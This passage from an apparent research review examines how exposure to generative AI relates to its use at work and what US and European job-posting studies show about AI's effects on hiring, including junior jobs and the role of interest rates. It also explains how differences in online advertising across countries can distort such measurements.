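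Surveys of firms give different figures again. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Finnish firms using AI rose by 17 percentage points in a year, to 55%. Results can differ widely even within one country. Hernæs and Kostøl cite two surveys of firms in Norway in 2025, one of which found that 30% used AI and the other 55%.

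### Why exposed workers do not all use it

The table below sets Richmond's estimates of exposure against Eurostat's figures for use at work:

| Country | Employment above OpenAI's exposure threshold | People aged 16 to 74 using generative AI for work, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | 60% | 26.6% |
| Denmark | 56% | 27.2% |
| Germany | 56% | 15.8% |
| France | 55% | 18.4% |
| Finland | 50% | 25.1% |
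| Italy | 49% | 8.0% |
| Hungary | 49% | 1.3% |

Finland and Italy have almost the same exposure to AI, but the share of people who use it for work is three times as high in Finland. A smaller share of Italians have jobs, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, studied the gap between exposure to AI and its use with a survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. In early 2024, interviewers asked them face to face whether they used AI at work, giving ChatGPT and similar tools as examples. The share who did ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Across all the countries, 1.5% of workers in the least exposed fifth of occupations used AI, compared with nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. Exposure is thus a good guide to who uses AI, but most workers did not use it even in the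 most exposed occupations.

Some of the link between exposure and AI use comes from the kind of people who do exposed work. Workers in occupations one standard deviation more exposed were 10 percentage points more likely to use AI. This gap fell to 6.6 points after adjusting for education and computer use, and to 4.9 after also adjusting for employers and industries.

Henseke then compared workers in the same occupation to see who used AI. Graduates were more likely to use it, as were people whose jobs involved solving problems and learning new things, and people with a say in how their workplace was run. Workplace size made no clear difference once he adjusted for the other factors. Men were more likely than women to use AI, by about 7.5 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations, even after adjusting for education, tasks and employer. Bick and colleagues found smaller differences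 in late 2025, so the gap may have narrowed.

The link between exposure and use also varied by country. In Romania and Portugal, workers in exposed occupations used AI hardly more than other workers. The share of workers who use a computer almost all the time best predicted the strength of the link, with a correlation of 0.88. Among countries with similar computer use, the link was stronger where more workers received training and where jobs involved more complex thinking, but it was not related to output per worker. With only 35 countries, Henseke could test these features only one at a time alongside computer use, so here too it is hard to separate the effects of national features that tend to occur together.

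Romania's apparently slow adoption of AI may partly reflect lower exposure. Henseke gave each occupation the same exposure score in all 35 countries, which assumes that its tasks are broadly similar across Europe. If Romanian office workers do fewer tasks that AI can help with, their true exposure is lower than their score. Lewandowski and colleagues found that computer use was the main source of such differences in tasks, and it was also the best predictor of AI use in Henseke's study. The two studies may therefore be partly measuring the same thing.

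Employers also matter, although researchers disagree about how much. Bick and colleagues attribute most of the gap in AI use between Europe and the United States to workers' characteristics, the mix of firms and how strongly employers encourage the use of AI. According to Kauhanen and Rouvinen, about 40% of Danish workers had used chatbots for work where their employer took no initiative, compared with 75% where the employer encouraged it. Employers may encourage AI where staff are already keen to use it, so this difference may overstate the effect of encouragement. Henseke gives more weight to workers' own skills and their influence at work.

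Using AI does not necessarily change what people do at work either. In Henseke's survey, AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say it had created new ones. But people whose jobs were already changing may have been more likely to take up AI. When he compared groups of occupations across countries, using an instrumental variable to address this, he found no clear effect of AI on the removal or creation of tasks. The survey took place less than two years after ChatGPT's release and did not ask how often people used AI.

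### Equal exposure, different use

An invented example shows how the three differences combine. The amount of work people do with AI depends on how many of them are in exposed occupations, how many of their tasks AI could help with, and how often they use it for those tasks:

work done with AI = share of workers in exposed occupations × share of their tasks that AI could help with × share of those tasks for which they use it

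To keep things simple, workers in other occupations have no exposed tasks.

| | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers in exposed occupations | 40% | 40% |
| Exposed tasks in those jobs, from American descriptions | 60% | 60% |
| Published exposure score | 24% | 24% |
| Exposed tasks in those jobs, in reality | 60% | 45% |
| Exposed tasks for which workers use AI | 50% | 20% |
| All work done with AI | 12% | 3.6% |

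Countries A and B have the same published AI exposure score because they have the same occupations and researchers used the same occupation descriptions for both. But people in country A do 12% of their work with AI, compared with 3.6% in country B.

If workers in B had the same tasks as those in A but kept their own habits of using AI, they would do 4.8% of their work with it. Differences in tasks would then explain 1.2 points of the 8.4-point gap between the countries, and differences in use would explain the other 7.2. If workers in B kept their own tasks but used AI as much as workers in A do for the same tasks, they would do 9% of their work with it. Differences in tasks would then explain 3 points and differences in use 5.4. The split depends on which difference we remove first. Averaging the two results gives 2.1 points for tasks and 6.3 for use, so differences in use explain three-quarters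 of the gap.

Suppose that employment in exposed occupations falls by 2%, relative to other occupations, for every 10% of their tasks that people do with AI. In A, people use AI for 30% of the tasks in those occupations, so employment falls by 6%. In B, they use it for 9% of the tasks, so employment falls by 1.8%. A researcher who saw only the equal exposure scores might conclude that labour laws in B had protected its workers, although employment responds to AI in the same way in both countries. If people in B used AI as much as people in A, the fall there would grow to 4.5% without any change in the law.

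## What US job-posting studies found

American firms adopted generative AI relatively early, so economists could look for signs of lost jobs in the US first. Many used job postings. A firm can stop advertising jobs long before its headcount changes, so a fall in demand for workers should show up early in postings. But a posting shows that an employer wanted to hire, not whether anyone got the job.

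Most of the studies below use job advertisements that Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass, collects from more than 65,000 sources, such as job boards and company websites. When these studies disagree, it is therefore more likely because they compared different things than because they used different advertisements.

### Before generative AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) used job postings from 2010 to 2018 to find workplaces whose tasks suited the AI of the time. These workplaces advertised for AI skills and hired fewer people for other jobs. But the study found no relationship between AI exposure and employment or wages across whole industries or occupations, as Liu and Webber (2026) point out in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*.

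Hiring can fall at exposed workplaces without a detectable fall across their industry. If those workplaces have 5% of an industry's jobs and cut their hiring by 10%, the industry's hiring falls by only 0.5%, which ordinary ups and downs would hide. AI may also have moved hiring from one workplace to another, as robots did among French manufacturers.

### Occupations that AI could replace

The largest estimates for generative AI come from *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (Liu, Wang and Yu, 2025), a World Bank paper based on 285 million Lightcast postings from 2018 to mid-2025. Because an exposure score alone does not show whether an employer could do without the worker, Liu, Wang and Yu also scored each occupation on how easily AI could substitute for a person. Routine work raises this substitution score, while responsibility for others, personal contact, physical presence and long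 training lower it. Secretaries and university teachers are both highly exposed to AI, but only secretaries have a high substitution score.

They counted the postings for each occupation in each industry and state every quarter, and compared occupations above and below the median substitution score. The estimated fall after ChatGPT's release depends heavily on what else they controlled for:

| Controls | Average | First year | Second year | Third year |
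| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent differences between jobs and places, and national ups and downs | −23% | −16% | −25% | −31% |
| The same, plus anything affecting a whole industry in one state | −18% | −12% | −20% | −25% |
| The same, plus anything affecting all occupations with similar AI exposure | −12% | −6% | −14% | −18% |

These figures are changes in logarithms, which slightly overstate large falls, so a listed fall of 18% is actually about 17%. Liu and colleagues prefer the bottom row because it compares secretaries with teachers rather than with workers such as bricklayers.

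The 18% covers postings at every level of experience. Entry-level postings, which asked for no more than two years of experience, fell by 10% in the first year and by 19% after that, while those asking for six years or more fell by 10% after the first year. This comparison leaves out the 55% or so of postings that don't mention experience. Postings fell most in administrative support, by 40%, and professional services, by 30%.

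To test whether chance could produce such results, the researchers picked half of all occupations at random, treated these as the vulnerable ones, and repeated this 400 times. In the first year, 6.5% of the random draws showed a fall at least as large as the real one. Only 0.25% did in the second year, and none did in the third. The evidence for an effect is therefore much weaker for 2023 than for 2024 and 2025.

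Their result also depends on which exposure score they use as a control. With their preferred score, postings for vulnerable and less vulnerable occupations moved together until ChatGPT's release. With an older AI index, or no exposure control, postings for vulnerable occupations were already falling before then. With a 2025 update of the preferred score, the effect was smaller and became statistically significant only in the second year.

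Liu and colleagues think their findings have implications for other countries that face the same technology. But they chose to study the United States partly because the main AI companies are there, and they expect this made AI spread sooner and faster in the US. That is a reason to expect a smaller or later effect elsewhere. They note that comparisons between countries are still lacking.

### The New York Fed's test

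Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also used Lightcast data but came to a different conclusion in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?*, published on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog in May 2026. They took their exposure scores from Anthropic, which rates a task higher if AI could do most of it, if people already use AI for it, and if they use AI to automate the task rather than just help with it. By this measure, 40% of American workers are in jobs with no exposure, and fewer than 10% are in jobs scoring 0.4 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

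The economists compared occupations scoring at least 0.2 with the rest, quarter by quarter from 2018. Postings for the more exposed occupations fell relative to the others, but the fall began before ChatGPT's release and did not clearly speed up afterwards. The gap also stopped growing after 2023. If AI were steadily replacing people, the gap should have kept widening as more firms adopted AI. Within the exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior jobs moved roughly in parallel.

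This looks a lot like the World Bank result without the exposure control. So the two teams largely agree that, in the raw data, exposed occupations started to decline relative to others before ChatGPT. They disagree about whether a finer comparison can separate AI's effect from that earlier decline.

A good argument for the finer comparison is that it removes the effect of any general slump in office hiring that hit secretaries and university teachers alike. But jobs with different substitution scores also differ in how much personal contact and physical presence they require, and demand for jobs that require more of these can grow for reasons unrelated to AI. Liu and colleagues show that postings for dentists rose by nearly 50% after ChatGPT's release, while those for secretaries fell by about half. AI probably didn't cause the increase for dentists. Their preferred estimate doesn't compare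 dentists directly with secretaries, because the two differ so much in exposure, but a similar difference between, for example, nurses and clerks in the same industry could still affect it.

The disagreement about junior jobs is harder to explain. Lisa Simon of the data company Revelio Labs found that US entry-level postings had fallen by more than 35% since January 2023, with the steepest drops in exposed jobs, while senior postings in those jobs rose. The New York Fed's economists used Lightcast's labels for junior and senior jobs, and Simon used a different set of postings.

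### Firms that recruit AI integrators

An occupation's score is the same whether or not a particular firm uses AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, therefore looked for the firms that had adopted it. In the May 2026 version, they follow 281,111 American firms through LinkedIn résumés and almost 200 million postings from Revelio Labs.

The researchers searched the postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", which left about 603,000. They then used a language model to pick out postings for "GenAI integrators", people whose job would be to build generative AI into the firm's work. This identified about 132,000 postings from 10,433 firms. These adopters made up under 4% of the firms but had 16% of the jobs.

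From 2015 to 2022, junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel. In the six quarters after the end of 2022, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. "Junior" refers to the level of the job, which Revelio estimates from the job title, the person's career so far and their age.

Adopters are larger than other firms and more often in technology or professional services, so other events may have hit them harder. Hosseini and Lichtinger dealt with this by adding a further comparison, between juniors and seniors inside the same firm. An invented example shows the calculation, with every group starting at 100 workers:

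| | Juniors, after | Seniors, after | Juniors minus seniors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopting firms | 96 | 112 | −16 |
| Other firms | 101 | 108 | −7 |
| Difference | | | −9 |

The last column cancels out any shock that hits everyone at adopting firms equally, or that hurts juniors equally at all firms. Only a shock that hurts juniors in particular, and more so at adopting firms, can produce the −9. The actual estimate was also about −9%, after adjusting for industry trends among juniors and seniors.

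Adopters reduced junior employment mostly by hiring less. Relative to other firms, an adopter hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter after 2022, while 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this a fall in hiring of about 80%, but they divide by the earlier average for all firms, and adopters are about five times as large as the rest. An average adopter hired about 30 people a quarter, around half of them juniors, so its junior hiring probably fell by closer to 25%. The lower estimate also fits the headcounts better, since a net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter adds up to about 17 in six quarters, or 8% of the roughly 225 juniors at a typical adopter.

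They also found signs of the displacement effect in the advertisements. Tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' junior postings but not in their senior ones, though the estimate for junior postings is only borderline statistically significant. Senior tasks did not move into junior jobs to replace them.

The fall in junior jobs began in early 2023, surprisingly soon after ChatGPT's release, since few firms can have reorganised their work within months. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms acted on what they expected AI to do. Leaving a vacancy empty is cheaper than dismissing someone later. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and mid-2023, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. If firms expected too much of AI, the fall may be temporary.

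Liu and Webber, who also had data on individual firms, found no fall in postings. They followed about a million firms from September 2023 to November 2025 and measured adoption by the share of a firm's postings that asked for AI skills. Firms with a higher share posted slightly more jobs over the next six months, and the difference disappeared after a year. Taken literally, the estimates mean that AI raised postings by 0.04% to 0.13% in 2025. Industries where more businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI did not post fewer jobs either.

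Hosseini and Lichtinger, by contrast, found that total postings at adopters fell from the start of 2023. The difference in dates may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and Webber compare each firm with its own average since September 2023, so that average already reflects any earlier fall. They also count all postings together, so a firm that advertises for one senior person instead of one junior shows no change. They acknowledge that some occupations may have lost postings while others gained.

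### Fewer exposed jobs, or different ones

These studies all treat a job as a fixed set of tasks or look mainly at the number of jobs, but employers can also keep a job and change its tasks. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, measured both kinds of change in a sample of 9.4 million Lightcast postings from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each posting and judge whether generative AI could substantially reduce the time each task takes. Two postings for accountants can therefore have different exposure to generative AI, and the average for accountants can change over time.

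They then split the change in average exposure into three parts:

change in average exposure = reallocation + redesign + interaction

Reallocation is the change that would have happened if employers had only posted a different mix of jobs. Redesign is the change that would have happened if the mix had stayed the same and only the tasks had changed. The interaction is what remains because both happened together. Suppose an economy has two kinds of job:

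| | Share of postings, before | Share, after | Exposure, before | Exposure, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office jobs | 60% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Care jobs | 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Average exposure falls from 0.34 to 0.26. The shift towards care jobs alone would have lowered it by 0.040, and the new tasks in office jobs alone by 0.048. These add up to 0.088, but the interaction between them makes the fall 0.008 smaller because there are now fewer office jobs to redesign.

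Reallocation explains 52% of the fall in exposure from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, redesign 39.5% and the interaction between them 8.5%. Reallocation accounts for 71% among senior postings, while the three contributed more evenly among junior postings. Neither an exposure score fixed before ChatGPT nor a simple count of vacancies would capture any of the redesign.

Wang and colleagues describe how advertised work changed, but their method cannot show why. If higher interest rates had reduced job postings for software developers, the drop would appear as reallocation away from exposed jobs. Average exposure had already peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

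### The dispute over interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). The increases began eight months before ChatGPT's release and continued for more than half a year after it, so the effects of the two on job postings are hard to separate.

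A payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues shows employment of young workers falling in occupations exposed to AI. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) attribute this to "the sharpest monetary policy tightening cycle in four decades". They argue that hiring for exposed jobs peaked in spring 2022, about when interest rates began to rise. In a slowdown, firms stop hiring and fewer people leave their jobs, so newcomers find fewer openings even if AI has taken over no work. Iscenko and Curto Millet don't rule out that AI will affect young workers later, and they recommend watching for it. Both work for Google, which sells AI, but economists at the New York Fed also found that the decline began before ChatGPT's release.

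Their account explains why young people would do badly in general, but it explains why those in exposed occupations did worse only if those occupations are more sensitive to interest rates. The payroll study's researchers tested this in a reply published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) in February. Using earlier estimates of how monetary policy affects different occupations, they found no sign that more exposed occupations were more sensitive.

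They also found that when they compared occupations within the same firm at the same time, the fall in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024, and they now think other factors explain at least part of the earlier decline. That weakens the case that AI caused the declines in 2023, including the early falls in the other studies. Liu and colleagues attribute the early fall they found to ChatGPT's rapid adoption, but even in late 2024 only about a quarter of American workers used generative AI on the job.

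Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the role of interest rates in another way. They used surprise changes in monetary policy from 2015 to 2021 to check whether firms that later adopted AI shrank more after a tightening. Junior employment at these firms did not fall more than at other firms, and their total employment grew slightly more. The test is useful because it covers a period before generative AI existed, but it cannot show how these firms would have reacted to a rate rise as steep as the one in 2022 and 2023.

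The period after interest rates stopped rising may be the best guide to whether they explain the gap. Liu and colleagues find that the gap keeps growing into 2025, which is hard to attribute to interest rates, though their effects can take a long time to fade. The New York Fed's economists find that it stops growing after 2023, which fits a single shock better. Evidence from other countries also helps, because central banks did not all act at the same time. An article in ProMarket describes a Swedish test based on these differences in timing.

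The studies differ in how well they guard against interest rates and other outside causes:

| Study | What it compares | What it controls for | What could still distort it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Occupations that AI could replace more or less easily | Trends in each state's industries, and trends shared by equally exposed occupations | Other reasons for growth in jobs that need personal contact |
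| Liberty Street Economics | More and less exposed occupations | Permanent differences between occupations, and national changes in hiring | Anything that affects exposed occupations differently, such as interest rates |
| Liu and Webber | Industries and firms with more and less AI | Permanent differences between industries, states or firms, and national changes each month | Growing firms may be keener to adopt AI |
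| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Juniors and seniors, at adopting and other firms | Anything affecting a whole firm, and industry trends for juniors and seniors | Events that hurt juniors mainly at adopting firms |
| Wang and colleagues | Advertised work over time | The mix of jobs, when measuring redesign | Any other cause of a change in hiring |

### What these studies estimate and what they do not

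The studies estimate:

- how far advertising for exposed or easily replaced occupations fell behind advertising for other occupations in the same country
- how junior employment changed at firms that recruit people to install AI, compared with firms that don't
- how much of the change in advertised work came from posting different jobs, and how much from changing the tasks in them.

They do not estimate:

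- the number of jobs that AI has added or removed in the United States, because comparisons between groups give relative effects, not aggregate ones
- pay. Few advertisements give good information about wages, which is why Liu and Webber left them out
- the effect on young people as such. A 45-year-old who changes career may apply for the same junior vacancy as a new graduate
- the effect of staff using chatbots on their own initiative. Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm where this happens as a non-adopter unless it also advertises for an integrator
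- how the effect would change under other labour laws or wage agreements, because every comparison is between Americans.

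## What a job posting measures in different countries

A study of another country can copy an American method exactly and still measure something different. How much hiring an advertisement represents depends on how employers look for staff and which websites researchers collect from. In simplified form:

postings counted = vacancies × share advertised on the sites collected ÷ vacancies per advertisement

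In this invented example, postings fall by 20% in three countries:

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vacancies | 10,000 → 8,000 | 10,000 → 10,000 | 10,000 → 10,000 |
| Share advertised on the sites collected | 60% → 60% | 60% → 48% | 60% → 60% |
| Vacancies per advertisement | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1.25 |
| Postings counted | 6,000 → 4,800 | 6,000 → 4,800 | 6,000 → 4,800 |

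Only employers in country A want fewer workers. Employers in B have moved to other websites or fill more jobs without advertising, and those in C list more jobs in each advertisement.

A constant difference in coverage matters much less. If employers in a fourth country always advertise 30% of their vacancies online, a 20% fall in vacancies appears as a 20% fall in postings. The results are misleading when coverage changes, or when demand for unrecorded jobs changes differently from demand for recorded ones.

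### From the decision to hire to the advertisement

A firm may look among its own staff before advertising a job. According to *Same Storm, Different Boats*, a study of Sweden by Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), this may be especially common for work with AI because people with the right skills are scarce. Internal moves probably also matter more where dismissal is expensive, since the firm has to keep its existing staff anyway. When firms fill jobs this way, postings would fall by more than the number of jobs.

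Firms that recruit from outside don't always advertise online. *Assessing the representativeness of online job advertisements* (Napierala, Kvetan and Branka, 2022) gives the examples of technology companies that receive enough unsolicited applications and bars that put a notice in the window. Small firms may find online recruitment too expensive. Employers are more likely to advertise online when the economy is growing or a job is hard to fill.

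Postings may therefore exaggerate booms and slumps. If vacancies fall by 10% in a slump and the share advertised online falls from 60% to 54%, postings fall by 19%. This could explain part of the decline in postings after 2022, and the exaggeration could be larger in some countries than in others.

One advertisement may cover several jobs, or none if the employer leaves the ad online after it stops recruiting. Norway has unusually detailed records of vacancies. *The Pay and Non-Pay Content of Job Ads* (2024) uses a public database of virtually all vacancies publicly advertised there. The database records how many openings each listing has and when the employer filled or withdrew it. Since 2015, about 80% of its entries have come from online job boards.

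### Sweden's public job site

Sweden's largest recruitment site, Platsbanken, belongs to the public employment service. Employers can post there for free, and in recent years they have published about 700,000 advertisements a year.

The site owes some of its reach to a law, phased in between 1976 and 1979, that required Sweden's private firms and local governments to report vacancies to the employment service. Exemptions included management posts, jobs lasting up to 10 days and posts meant for a current employee (Cronert, 2019, *Is regulatory compliance by employers possible without enforcement?*). The authorities fined employers only twice in 30 years. Parliament ended the duty in July 2007 for everyone except central government agencies, which had a separate rule.

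Cronert compared employers that no longer had to post vacancies after the repeal with agencies that still did. Posting fell substantially among the exempted employers, even though almost nobody had enforced the law. Lodefalk and colleagues, citing the published version of the study, put the fall at up to about 18%. A change in the law can therefore reduce postings with no change in hiring. Sweden's repeal came long before generative AI, so it can't explain the recent decline, but the old requirement helps explain why the site has broader coverage than public job sites elsewhere.

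Few Swedes get their jobs through the service, however. In 2006, 9% of people who changed jobs and 13% of unemployed people who found work did so through it. By 2023 these shares had risen by only one and two percentage points, respectively. Most employers fill vacancies through personal contacts and direct approaches. The advertisements can still be a good guide to demand if the number of vacancies filled in other ways rises and falls with them, but researchers can't check this with Platsbanken data alone.

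Swedish data also show how much it matters whether researchers count advertisements or jobs. The figures below are monthly averages per occupation, from the sample that Lodefalk and colleagues used:

| Occupations by exposure to generative AI | Advertisements | Vacancies | Vacancies per advertisement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least exposed | 100 | 257 | 2.6 |
| Second group | 198 | 429 | 2.2 |
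| Third group | 200 | 308 | 1.5 |
| Most exposed | 181 | 259 | 1.4 |

In Sweden, an advertisement for cleaners or construction labourers often covers several jobs, while an advertisement for an economist usually covers a single job. The most exposed group therefore has about 27% of the advertisements but only 21% of the vacancies. A database that doesn't record the number of vacancies would give exposed work too much weight in the national total. Lodefalk and colleagues' estimates hardly changed, however, when they counted vacancies instead of advertisements.

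They also considered competition from LinkedIn and specialist sites, which probably attract more advertisements for office jobs exposed to AI. They argue that this competition would make AI's effect on postings look worse than it is. That would happen only if advertisements for these jobs were leaving Platsbanken faster than others, since a constant shortfall would cancel out in a comparison over time.

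Public job sites in different countries can attract different employers. According to *Multilingual hierarchical classification of job advertisements for job vacancy statistics* (2024), Polish public employment offices receive a disproportionate number of low-paid jobs. They also receive many public-sector jobs, because public bodies' internal rules often oblige them to post there. A comparison of Polish and Swedish public job sites would therefore cover different parts of the two labour markets.

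### How the large databases collect postings

Lightcast combines advertisements from many websites and removes duplicates, whereas the job site Indeed relies on its own platform. A single site may cover only part of the market. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) cites estimates that CareerBuilder covered 35% of US vacancies and Reed covered 40% of UK vacancies.

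The EU has its own system for collecting online job advertisements, run by its statistical office, Eurostat, and its vocational training agency, Cedefop. *Delivering evidence from online job advertisements* (Cedefop and Eurostat, 2025) describes how it works. Experts in each country search for job sites in the national language and rate them for quality and importance. The system downloads advertisements from the chosen sites, merges those with the same description and location, and assigns each remaining advertisement to an occupation. Separate postings for identical jobs at one workplace therefore probably count as one.

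For countries already in the system, the team selected new sites only from its two highest priority groups, but it considered every potential source in Norway and Iceland to add those countries faster. Websites sometimes block the software, so a fall in postings could mean that the system has lost access to a large site. This is a particular risk in small countries with few sites.

Companies have published reassuring checks of their own data:

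- Lightcast reports that since 2013 its monthly US figures have averaged 99.1% of the job openings in the official survey.
- For Britain, Lightcast reports a correlation of 0.87 with official vacancies over ten years.
- Indeed Hiring Lab's *Comparing Indeed Data with Public Employment Statistics* (2024) also finds that total online postings follow official vacancies well, including the sharp fall at the start of the pandemic.

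These checks concern totals, which can be right even when the mix of jobs is wrong. Lightcast says its data can under-represent construction, food preparation and the arts. An OECD paper, *How well do online job postings match national sources*, compared Lightcast's data with official figures for Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. The data matched considerably better by region than by industry or occupation. Studies of AI mostly compare occupations, so they depend on one of the weaker parts of the data.

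### Which jobs are over-represented

Napierala and colleagues tested the EU database against official surveys for the last quarter of 2020. For occupations, they used people who had started a new job in the previous three months as a stand-in for vacancies, then checked whether each occupational group's share of online advertisements fell within the survey's margin of error.

High-skilled occupations had too large a share of job advertisements in every country compared except Estonia, and middle- and low-skilled occupations had too small a share. Capital cities and industrial regions also tended to be over-represented. Finance and professional services usually had too many advertisements and public administration too few. The benchmark, survey data on new hires, is also imperfect, because fewer people now answer such surveys and new hires are not the same as vacancies.

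The problem also exists outside Europe. In Australia in 2018, managers and professionals made up 52.8% of online advertisements but only 36.2% of employment, according to *Adaptively selecting occupations to detect skill shortages from online job ads* (2019). If demand for these two groups fell by 20% and demand for everyone else stayed the same, total advertisements would fall by 10.6%. Weighting the groups by employment would reduce the fall to 7.2%. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in hiring, since groups that change jobs more frequently need more advertisements, but a total from online postings can still exaggerate a slump in office work.

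Comparing occupations separately avoids this weighting problem, but some occupations have too few advertisements. Cedefop's *Utilising online job advertisements to identify labour market imbalances* (2026) started with about 134 million EU advertisements from 2021 to 2024. Only 308 occupations had at least 50 advertisements in 2023–24 in more than half of the member states. Of these, 81 were professional occupations and only two were in agriculture. The data therefore give the worst coverage of workers with little exposure to AI, who usually serve as the comparison group.

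It is harder to check how well online postings cover firms of different sizes, partly because some advertisements don't name the employer. Napierala and colleagues report that large firms use social media for recruiting more often than small ones. Large firms also tend to adopt AI earlier, so online postings probably overrepresent the firms where AI has spread furthest. The distortion should be greater in countries where small firms employ more of the workforce.

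Because of such problems, *Inferring job vacancies from online job advertisements* (2021) concluded that the EU data could not yet be used to estimate the total number of vacancies, although results for some countries and industries were promising.

### Routes into work that postings record poorly

Many young Germans and Swiss start their careers as apprentices. Apprenticeships don't count as vacancies in statistics or labour law, so researchers may filter out advertisements for them, and a database that includes these advertisements measures something different from one that doesn't. A firm that keeps an apprentice as an employee may never advertise the job, and Napierala and colleagues warn that labour force surveys may not record the change as a new hire either.

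Swiss apprenticeships also show that young people can react to AI before employers do. Kauhanen and Rouvinen report that Goller and colleagues found young people searched much less for apprenticeship vacancies after ChatGPT's release, especially in occupations that require strong language and reasoning skills. The number of signed contracts did not fall at first, but the quality of applicants fell in the most exposed occupations, such as commercial employee. If employers then take longer to fill these places, their advertisements stay online longer, and the number open at any time could rise even though AI had made the occupation less attractive to applicants.

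Public employers often recruit through competitions or formal notices. In countries such as France, Italy and Spain, one competition can fill many jobs, so halving the number of jobs on offer may leave the number of notices unchanged. Jobs for teachers and health workers are less likely to be advertised online, according to a Eurostat release reprinted by EU Reporter. But Napierala and colleagues found that the education sector's share of advertisements was about right in most countries, so the shortfall in online advertising may vary by occupation within the sector.

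Large Japanese companies have traditionally recruited university students in a yearly round and hired them as a group when they graduate. Large Korean companies long used similar rounds, though many now hire throughout the year. A company that cuts its intake from 200 graduates to 100 may still publish a single posting. In Korea, the move to year-round hiring could also raise the number of postings without creating any jobs. The size of each intake would be a better measure of entry-level hiring than the number of postings.

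In many middle-income countries, employers find much of their staff through relatives, friends or people who come in to ask for work. Online postings come mostly from larger firms and city offices. A fall in postings may therefore mean fewer openings for graduates seeking office work, but it is weak evidence about everyone else. The OECD has tested Lightcast's postings data in four English-speaking countries and, in *How well do online job postings match national sources in European countries?*, in ten European ones. Those results can't be used to correct postings data from countries such as India or Mexico.

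### Matching occupations across countries

Researchers have to translate occupation codes to use American exposure scores abroad. In the Finnish study by Kauhanen and Rouvinen, the number of occupations fell from 923 to 410 because the international classification, ISCO-08, has broader groups. The translation lost detail, but the 410 occupations still covered 99.3% of Finnish workers with a valid occupation code.

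Their Claude-based measure went through three conversions, which reduced 749 occupations to 296 and left about a fifth of workers without a score.

Broader occupational groups can hide an effect. Suppose one international group combines two American occupations of equal size, with exposure scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and is given their average, 0.6. If AI reduces demand by 10% in the first occupation and not at all in the second, demand across the group falls by only 5%. Lodefalk and colleagues averaged scores in this way when they translated the American scores into Swedish codes. They matched 341 of 369 occupations, and 85% fell into the same quarter of the exposure ranking as under their own Swedish index.

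Job postings need another step to work out the occupation from the advertisement. Employment service staff do this in Norway and Poland, while the EU system uses software. Cedefop and Eurostat compared the software's codes with experts' judgements for samples of advertisements in five countries. The share of correct codes varied widely between countries, partly because job titles are harder to classify in some languages.

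The last column of the table shows how such errors could change a hypothetical result. Suppose postings in exposed occupations really fall by 20% and those in equally numerous, less exposed occupations don't change. Suppose also half of the wrong codes move an advertisement from one group to the other.

| Country | Correct codes | Measured gap when the true gap is −20 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
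| United Kingdom | 94% | −19 |
| Italy | 70% | −14 |
| Germany | 67% | −13 |
| Spain | 66% | −13 |
| Finland | 46% | −9 |

Even if the effects on jobs were identical, the measured gap would be twice as large in Britain as in Finland. Many real errors are probably between similar occupations and would distort the gap less. A newer method using language models raised accuracy to 63% in Finland and 81% in Spain, but Cedefop and Eurostat had only piloted it. Kauhanen and Rouvinen's study avoids this problem because it uses occupation codes from a national register instead of advertisements.

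### Postings that mention AI

Some studies instead count advertisements that ask for AI skills. AI World's *27 paces* (2026), based on Lightcast data, puts their share at 2.5% of all postings in the United States and around 1% in many EU countries. In Poland, the number rose from about 550 in 2018 to 56,000 in 2025, though part of this increase may reflect better collection of Polish advertisements.

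Indeed Hiring Lab counted the job titles for which employers had used terms such as "AI" in at least five postings. In the first quarter of 2026, there were 822 such titles in the United States, up from 159 three years earlier, and 288 in Germany. It left out Italy because "ai" is a common Italian word that appears in many unrelated job titles. An employer may mention AI because the job requires it, or to make the company look innovative.

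These counts measure demand for AI skills, which range from basic familiarity with chatbots to building new models. *Solving Europe's AI Talent Equation*, from the think tank interface, divides these skills into three levels. The counts don't measure displacement. A company that stops hiring translators because it uses a chatbot publishes no advertisement for them, so the decision doesn't appear in a count of AI jobs. Demand for AI skills and displacement can also occur at the same firm. The American companies that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied were advertising for people to install generative AI while they hired fewer junior workers.

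## Job-posting studies outside the United States

The American dispute over whether interest rates or AI reduced job postings depends largely on timing. Swedish economists tested the timing with Swedish postings. Studies of Britain and other English-speaking countries have since proposed remote work as an alternative explanation, and a study of 39 countries has tested whether national rules change the size of the effect.

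### Sweden's timing test

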